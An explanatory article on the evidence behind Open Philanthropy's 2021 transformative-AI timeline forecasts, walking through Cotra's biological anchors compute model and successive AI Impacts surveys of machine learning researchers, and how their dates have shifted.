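# The evidence behind the 2021 forecasts of transformative AI, and how it has held up

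## What exactly was forecast in 2021, and how can it be judged before its dates arrive?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a very high level of ability. Earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computation a human brain performs, followed the falling price of computer hardware, and expected human-level AI once that much computing became cheap. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, according to an interview by Filan (2021) with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra thought those dates were too early because the writers had left out the cost of finding the right program to run on the hardware. Around 2020, she and her colleagues began writing long technical reports to try to improve on these forecasts.

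Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), summarized the reports in three probabilities. In his essay *AI timelines*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September 2021, he put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Open Philanthropy, which makes some of its grants with the very long-run future in mind, wanted the numbers to help it decide how much to spend on AI and on what sort of work. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether anyone could make a plausible case that transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the funder could spend more on AI risk and make quite specific bets, because it would have a fair idea of which institutions would build the AI and with what methods. If transformative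 AI wasn't plausible for 30 years, slow investments such as working with high-school students would look better.

The date 2036 is older than the reports. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He based this largely on undocumented conversations, above all with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Cotra called the exact year "a little arbitrary". So Open Philanthropy was already acting on the 10% figure when its staff wrote the reports that ended up supporting it. The reports may still be right, but they did not reach the figure independently.

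### What would count as transformative AI

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI is AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which is too vague to judge a forecast by. His 2016 essay defines it more firmly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also listed some conditions that would probably be enough for AI to qualify. The easiest to check is that AI can do, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016.

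Cotra expressed the idea as a growth rate. The world economy now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years; with transformative AI it would grow a little over 30% a year, doubling every two and a half. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, found that readers still imagined something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* he plotted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution's effect on them is far larger than that of the Black Death or either world war. He also noted that the 2036 claim was only that a change of this size might be more or less locked in by then, even if it had not yet happened. Growth statistics for 2036 might therefore not settle whether the claim was right.

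Karnofsky also used a more concrete concept of his own, PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI, in one system or many, that can take over essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He reasons that the supply of human minds limits research, and that systems able to do the research themselves, including research into making more such systems, would lift that limit. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a companion post on the burden of proof, gives the same three probabilities for "something PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative.

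*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. For part of the sample in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is much easier than beating human workers at every task.

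Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, used the term to mean software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general. Toner observes that it once seemed such differences might hardly matter in practice. That would be true if machines improved steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a person and met every definition at about the same time.

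If they do not climb that way, a system could meet one definition and not another. Software might run a research programme from end to end, reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, directing robotic laboratories and improving its own successors, yet be unable to repair a boiler or nurse a patient as cheaply as a person can. It would be PASTA, and very probably transformative, but not HLMI, since people would still do some jobs better. Whether it was AGI in Davidson's sense would depend on how it handled thinking tasks unrelated to research. Conversely, machines that could do every job but that nobody had yet deployed would meet the survey's definition without changing the economy.

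### The evidence behind the numbers

Karnofsky's summary table draws on nine pieces of work. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy produced six of them. The nine pieces amount to seven lines of evidence, and only some of these yield a probability.

| Line of evidence | What Karnofsky took from it | Origin and outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 | Outside researchers |
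| Compute model based on comparisons with the brain ("biological anchors") | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | Open Philanthropy; machine learning researchers reviewed it. The brain estimate beneath it drew on over 20 conversations with experts but has no published reviews |
| Prior based only on the time and effort spent on AI so far | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | Open Philanthropy; academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed it |
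| Economic theory on growth above 30% a year | No date; economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century | Open Philanthropy; economists reviewed it |
| Extrapolation of long-run economic history | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 | Open Philanthropy; no review |
| History of earlier AI predictions | No number; people exaggerate how overhyped the field was | Open Philanthropy; no review |
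| Debate on whether any one century is likely to be the most important | No number; this century looks unusual even before one considers AI | Outside essays |

Only the survey, the compute model and the prior give a probability for each date, and Karnofsky did not weight them equally. Their simple average is just under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, about ten points below his figures in both years. He used the prior to ask how sceptical a person should be before looking at any detail, and relied on the compute model for the dates. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls that model the most informative forecast he knows and describes his own best guesses as similar to its results.

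That model measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, not a speed. A machine running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model would need and when somebody could afford it. She used that date as a stand-in for when transformative AI would arrive, but granted that a lack of data or suitable training environments could delay it.

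In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, their entry in a 2022 contest to find fault with influential work, Simon and Vasco checked whether Karnofsky's headline forecast follows from the reports. They fitted two kinds of curve to the 2036 and 2100 figures from each of the three sources that give probabilities, then combined the curves in several ways. The results ranged from 8 to 25% for 2036, 11 to 42% for 2060, and 18 to 80% for 2100. Karnofsky's figures for 2036 and 2100 fall within these ranges, but his 50% for 2060 is higher than any of their results.

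Simon and Vasco did not think this damaging, and their first argument is reasonable. They had fitted the curves without using any data for 2060, and both the survey and the compute model, read directly, put the probability for that year at about one half. Their other argument is weaker. They noted that weighting each source by how narrow its fitted curve is gives the compute model 65%, the survey 30% and the prior 5%. But any source that places most of its probability after 2100 gets a wide curve, and therefore a small weight, whatever its merits, so the formula does not show that the prior deserves so little weight.

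They concluded that the forecast was reasonable, but asked for a clearer definition of transformative AI and a statement of how much weight each source had received. The definition matters because the survey was about HLMI, the compute model was about growth, and the prior was about AGI. Karnofsky answered in a footnote that all of these are at least as demanding as PASTA, so the figures should, if anything, be too low for PASTA, though he did not think the gap was a major issue. Simon and Vasco wanted a reason for thinking the gap was minor. It is large if machines can automate research many years before they can do every job.

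### Why 2036 will not settle it

The three probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% for 2060 includes the 10% for 2036. If "more than 10%" is read as exactly 10%, the forecast gives a 40% chance of arrival between 2037 and 2060, about 17% for the rest of the century, and a third for later or never. The median date is 2060, which means the forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Someone making this forecast should be only mildly surprised if it arrives in 2045 or 2080.

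If someone gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, neither outcome would refute them. They thought non-arrival was nine times as likely as arrival, and things with a 10% chance do happen. "More than 10%" is also only a lower bound, which both 11% and 45% satisfy.

The outcome would still provide some evidence, though arrival would tell us much more than non-arrival. Arrival by 2036 would favour the forecaster who said 10% over a sceptic who said 1% by ten to one, while non-arrival would favour the sceptic by only 99 to 90. Forecasters normally make hundreds of predictions, so others can check whether the events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Karnofsky had no such record for questions of this kind, and he admits in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that this makes his estimate hard for outsiders to evaluate.

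### What can be checked sooner

One test is to compare the forecast's inputs with data. The compute model assumes particular rates for the fall in hardware prices, the growth of spending on training runs and algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how much the method relied on steady growth in such quantities. People can measure these rates, and if they turn out faster than assumed, the model's date moves earlier even if nothing else in it changes. Karnofsky named hardware, software and the size of AI models among the things to watch. But data on chip prices won't narrow Cotra's estimate of the compute that a transformative model needs, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

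Another test compares intermediate predictions with outcomes. Karnofsky suggested watching whether some tasks stay out of reach however much training a system gets, and whether AI models outperform animals with brains of similar size. If they do outperform those animals, the forecasting model has probably overestimated how large a system must be to automate science. He also cautioned that machines do not acquire abilities in the order that people do. A computer played chess at a superhuman level in 1997, but telling cats from dogs in photographs was still hard enough for a public contest in 2013. If an AI reaches a milestone ten years early, forecasters misjudged that milestone, but working out how much closer automated science is takes a separate argument.

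The last test is how later forecasts move. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was 2055 on the day Karnofsky published. Simon and Vasco report that it was 2040 by 29 May 2022. One such change could be noise, but a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the original forecast was too late, because forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. However, forecasters read the same reports and each other's work, so a dozen revised dates may reflect a single piece of news.

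## How did the biological anchors model turn brain comparisons into a date?

*Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the model by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, explains that Cotra separately estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford that much. Price lists and company accounts provide some evidence about the date. Nobody in 2020 could measure the compute requirement, because nobody had trained a transformative model. So Cotra used several quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, each as a rough guide to the requirement. She called these quantities biological anchors.

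She released the draft on 18 September 2020. It ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked people not to share the draft's graphics on social media because it might well contain errors.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) had in mind a single model that could bring about her tenfold rise in economic growth by itself. She saw two ways this could happen. The model might do so many different jobs that large parts of the economy sped up almost at once, or it might speed up research on some other transformative technology by much more than ten times.

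### The brain's computation

The first input is an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, which he describes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

The most direct method is to count signals. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If reproducing a signal's effect at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to about 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain whose function engineers can already imitate, worked out a physical upper limit from the brain's energy use, and looked at how much information its cells can send one another. In a summary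 for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to write.

Cotra adopted 10^15 as her median, with a long tail of higher values. Before applying this brain figure to an AI model, she had to adjust it for how good current algorithms are. Rohin Shah explains why in his summary of the draft for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment. An analyst who used the brain figure directly in 1980 would also have got 10^15, although the algorithms of 1980 needed far more computation than those of 2020 to do the same thing.

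Her evidence for the size of this adjustment was thin. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy. Cotra also compared AI models with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used somewhat more and seemed more sophisticated. A transformative model could also do without many skills that humans had to evolve, which she thought might reduce the computation it needed by a factor of ten. She settled on ten times the brain's figure, or 10^16 FLOP per second, and made the spread around it much wider.

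### From the size of the model to the cost of training it

Running a model is cheap compared with training it. To get from one to the other, Cotra used a formula with four parts:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, and H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

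F is the 10^16 from the previous step. To get P from F, Cotra needed the FLOP used per parameter each time a network processes an input, which is about 1 to 100 in ordinary neural networks, and the number of such passes per second. She thought 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough, since people read about four words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Dividing F by both figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

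The exponent α describes how fast the need for data grows with model size. Theory suggested that the two grow in proportion, which would make α equal to 1. Studies of real networks had found 0.37, 0.74 and 1.39, depending on what they measured, and Cotra chose 0.8. At that value, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points. It also takes ten times as much computation to run on each one, so a tenfold error in model size becomes about a sixtyfold error in the computation needed for training.

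Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Learning a game takes a person hours, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, and training it takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such a model.

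For the transformative model, the same constants give about 6 × 10^14 data points, but the Alignment Newsletter gives a median of 10^13. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions together, not single values, and her results centre on roughly H × 10^30 FLOP. The sixtyfold disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty about H.

### Effective horizon length

A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, so each data point takes about a second. When a model is learning to run a company, it may take years to see whether a decision was good. If each data point takes a year, training requires about 30 million times as much compute as it would if each took a second. Cotra called this duration, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

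Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas a professional player trains for a few years. GPT-3 read for the equivalent of 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would meet problems that were not in its training data, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. She thought they would have to train a model to be good at learning, an approach called meta-learning.

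Natural selection seems to have done something similar, with feedback about once a generation. In the animals that humans evolved from, a generation lasted months or years. It might therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

But there are several ways around this. A person can judge a single step in a long task without waiting for the outcome, much as parents reward children for doing homework whose benefits come years later. Researchers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of addition do. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Its short-term tactics were so strong that mediocre strategy was good enough.

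How much these tricks save depends on the mixture of short and long experience that training requires. Cotra built a small spreadsheet in which a share q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. No experiment in 2020 could determine which was closer to the truth, and a later review, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, reported that it was quite hard to get any quantitative predictions out of the idea.

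Instead of choosing one value, she split the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and made each a separate anchor:

- Short horizon, from 1 second to 17 minutes, needs a median of 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizon, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
- Long horizon, from about 12 days to 32 years, needs 10^38 FLOP.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The other three anchors got much less of her time.

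The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training used. Cotra did not think 2020 methods could learn as efficiently as a child, because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets and babies are probably born with some knowledge of faces, language and physical objects. She therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, which gave a median of 10^27 FLOP.

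Under the genome anchor, the transformative model runs on as much computation as in the neural network anchors and trains over horizons of 1 to 32 years, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The reasoning is that evolution only had to search among compact genomes that build large brains, not among all possible brains. The median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second. She also argued that if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the model that learns video games would have cost under $3 million to train, and someone would probably have built it already.

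For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, which gives 10^25 FLOP per second. Neurons have existed for around 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP. Researchers could surely improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations, which is a reason to lower the figure. Cotra did not lower it, partly because she might have missed some of evolution's computation, and she admitted that this was "an easy fudge".

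### Ruling out the cheapest cases and setting the weights

Several of these distributions gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP had been enough for a transformative model, some company would have trained one, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and gradually reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost almost none.

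She then set the weights, working down from the anchor that needs the most compute. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Her main reason was that machines had already matched some products of evolution, such as object recognition, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough, which leaves 10% for evolution. She considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default because it includes no shortcuts. She expected some shortcuts to work, so she put only 15% there and 30% on the medium horizon. She gave 20% to the short horizon, 10% to the genome and 5% to the lifetime anchor. For the remaining 10%, where no anchor is high enough, she assumed that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

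These weights are Cotra's own judgement, and she presented them that way. She thought someone could defend a figure as low as one third where she had put 80%.

### Money, hardware and algorithms

The second half of the model is much shorter. It has three quantities, each of which grows at a steady percentage rate and then levels off.

The first input is spending on training. AlphaStar's final training run, the most expensive in any published paper, cost about $1 million, and Cotra thought unpublished runs might have cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the figure to double every two years after that. To set a ceiling, according to the Alignment Newsletter, she estimated from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years, then raised this to 1% a year for five years because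 AI would be worth more. The whole project could therefore cost 5% of one year's GDP. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of that, the most anyone would spend on it is 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year.

The next quantity is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Cotra put it at about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, an estimate she called optimistic, and 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She had it double every two and a half years and level off at around 10^24 by 2100. Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts from 2021, that she assumed training runs would use about a third of the chips' theoretical speed, and that six further orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is half the progress of the previous 60 years. He also lists the sources of a 144-fold gain she thought might come over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors,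 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 8 from cheaper manufacturing and longer production runs. Cotra said her forecast of computation per dollar was probably the least informed part of the model.

The last is algorithmic progress. The best measurement at the time came from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the compute needed for image recognition and nobody could do that yet for a transformative model. She also capped the total gain at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, with higher caps for anchors that required more compute.

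### Working one anchor through to a year

Let S(t) be spending on the largest training run in year t, E(t) the FLOP a dollar buys, R the FLOP an anchor requires with 2020 algorithms, and A(t) the gain from algorithms since 2020. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

S(t) × E(t) ≥ R / A(t)

For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, R is 3 × 10^34, and the requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold. The calculation below simplifies Cotra's curves by letting each quantity grow at its full rate until it reaches its ceiling. The spending ceiling starts from an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020.

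| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2043 | $414 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |
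| 2044 | $427 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the required computation is about 13 million times what anyone can afford. By 2044 spending has grown about 430-fold, computation per dollar about 190-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 180-fold, which together closes the gap. Algorithmic progress reaches its limit in 2040 and spending in 2043, after which almost all further growth has to come from cheaper hardware. Cotra's curves level off gradually as they approach their limits, so her version gives a somewhat later year.

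The same simplified calculation gives a year for every anchor:

| Anchor | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest algorithmic gain | Median affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
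| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |
| None of these | Higher still | 10% | – | – | Not this century |

The initial compute estimates for the genome and medium-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten, but their forecast dates differ by only a year because Cotra assumed faster algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor.

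### From six anchors to one distribution

Each anchor is a spread of possible requirements, often many orders of magnitude wide, and the years in the table are only for the middle of each spread. To get an overall probability for a year, Cotra took the share of each anchor's distribution that is affordable by then, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results:

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[Rᵢ ≤ S(t) × E(t) × Aᵢ(t)]

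The sum comes to roughly 15% by 2036. Most of this comes from the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, and the cheaper half of the short-horizon anchor, which has a weight of 20%. By the middle of the 2040s, the medians of four anchors with a combined weight of 65% are affordable. But reaching an anchor's median adds only half its weight to the total, which does not pass 50% until 2052.

This calculation treats only the compute requirement as uncertain. Cotra used a single figure for the compute that somebody could afford in a given year, so the published curve leaves out uncertainty about future spending and chip prices. She addressed that uncertainty by rerunning the model with other inputs, which gave 2040 as the most aggressive median she found plausible and 2080 as the most conservative.

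Using other people's inputs can move the date further. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's compute requirements but replaced her figures for spending, hardware and algorithms with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. This moved the median to about 2090. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

### What the model left out

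Karnofsky told readers they could roughly read Cotra's chart as the probability that transformative AI has been developed by a given year. Strictly, it shows the probability that someone can afford the final training run by then. The Alignment Newsletter lists other reasons she gave why development could take longer, besides a possible lack of data or training environments. Making the system reliable may take extra years, and so may solving problems that appear only during development. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a loss of interest in AI could stop the research altogether.

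The model also includes no explicit delay between when the compute becomes affordable and when the AI design is ready. Cotra defined the 2020 requirement as the compute that would be enough if researchers had about two to five years to work out how to use it. If they start only when the compute becomes affordable, those years must be added to the forecast date. Long horizons are also difficult because an AI system can't train at human speed if each data point takes a year of experience. It would have to run thousands of times faster, and people could then supply only a tiny part of its feedback.

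Other omissions make the forecast too late. Cotra modelled one system with roughly the same balance of abilities as a person. A system far better than people at some things and worse at others, or a collection of narrower systems, might be cheaper to train and still transform the economy. Progress in hardware and algorithms will probably slow down near her ceilings without stopping completely. Her model also kept the weights on the different horizons fixed, although she expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons by 2030 or 2040 and wrote that a more accurate model would move weight towards the short horizon over time.

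Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out for the median, and she rounded 2052 to 2050. She did not think they cancel out for every year. A cheaper route takes time to find, so the model's probabilities are probably too high for early years and too low for late ones.

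## What did AI researchers expect, and how have their answers moved?

Of the three sources that gave Karnofsky a probability for each date, only the survey of AI researchers came from outside Open Philanthropy. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it with colleagues in 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 people answered, about 21% of those contacted. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times.

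The researchers' pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2061. Karnofsky took the answers to imply about a 20% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060, which matched his own median date. Whether this is strong outside support for his forecast depends on which of two survey questions one uses.

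### Every task or every occupation?

Some respondents answered a differently worded question about when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their pooled answer was about 120 years, compared with 45 years from respondents asked about every task.

The answers to the two questions were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though they ought to be much the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The instructions for both questions also tell respondents to ignore adoption and anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

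*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons why answers to the tasks and occupations questions differ by decades, but says the cause is unknown. Only the tasks question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which could explain so large a gap only if respondents thought such a disruption quite likely. Before the occupations question, respondents also give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Working through real jobs may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also picture more physical work when they think about jobs, or predict when employers will adopt the machines rather than when machines could do the work.

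A second effect comes from the form of the answer. Half the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half are given years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers to the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and their medians show both effects.

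| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Each researcher received one of the two questions at random, so the two columns come from similar groups of experts. They gave a 30% chance within 20 years under one wording and a 2% chance under the other.

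### From three answers to a pooled date

Each respondent supplies only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers to get a probability for every year. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. Some misses are large. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found the pooled forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

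How the curves are combined makes much more difference. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The mean chance given for automating every occupation within 20 years was 12%, while the median was 2%, because most people gave almost no chance and a minority gave a high one. Over longer periods, the mean falls below the median because a minority still think automation is unlikely. Compared with the median, the mean therefore gives earlier dates for low probabilities and later dates for high ones, but changes the year with an even chance much less.

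With mean pooling, the answers to even the occupations question in the 2023 survey reached a 10% chance by 2037, close to Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036. But the typical respondent gave a far lower chance, so this agreement comes from a minority who gave very early dates.

The mean makes sense if each respondent is equally likely to be right, while the median describes the typical respondent. Adamczewski used the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%. This method doesn't work on the survey data because many respondents answered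 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's largest change was to treat the tasks and occupations questions as two versions of one question and give them equal weight. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey was 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The tasks question alone gives an even chance by 2047, and the occupations question alone gives one by 2116. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either result. Six of them gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

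The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single date doesn't show. In the combined forecast, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% that HLMI would exist by 2048. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Few seem to have known how much they disagreed, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

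### Six years of little change, then a jump

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The table leaves out *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports another team's 2019 survey. That team reworded so many questions that much of its data is not directly comparable, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

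Between 2016 and 2022, OpenAI built GPT-3 and the cost of the largest training runs rose steeply, but researchers' pooled date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only a year. Their date for the automation of all occupations moved later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By October 2023, the pooled date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in 2022, and the researchers surveyed gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

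The 2023 survey also reached a different set of people, which might have caused some of the change. It covered researchers published in six venues, up from two in 2022, and offered each participant $50. AI Impacts had first tried the survey on about 1,000 researchers with payment and another 1,000 without. But the wider range of venues had no notable effect on opinion, and even respondents given the form of question that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so most of the jump was probably a real change of mind.

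Who chose to reply may also have skewed the results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate from 18,459 working email addresses. If people who expect advanced AI soon were more likely to reply, the pooled dates are too early. Paying respondents should reduce this bias by giving uninterested people a reason to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Seniority made little difference to whether respondents feared an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, but this does not show whether it affected the dates they gave.

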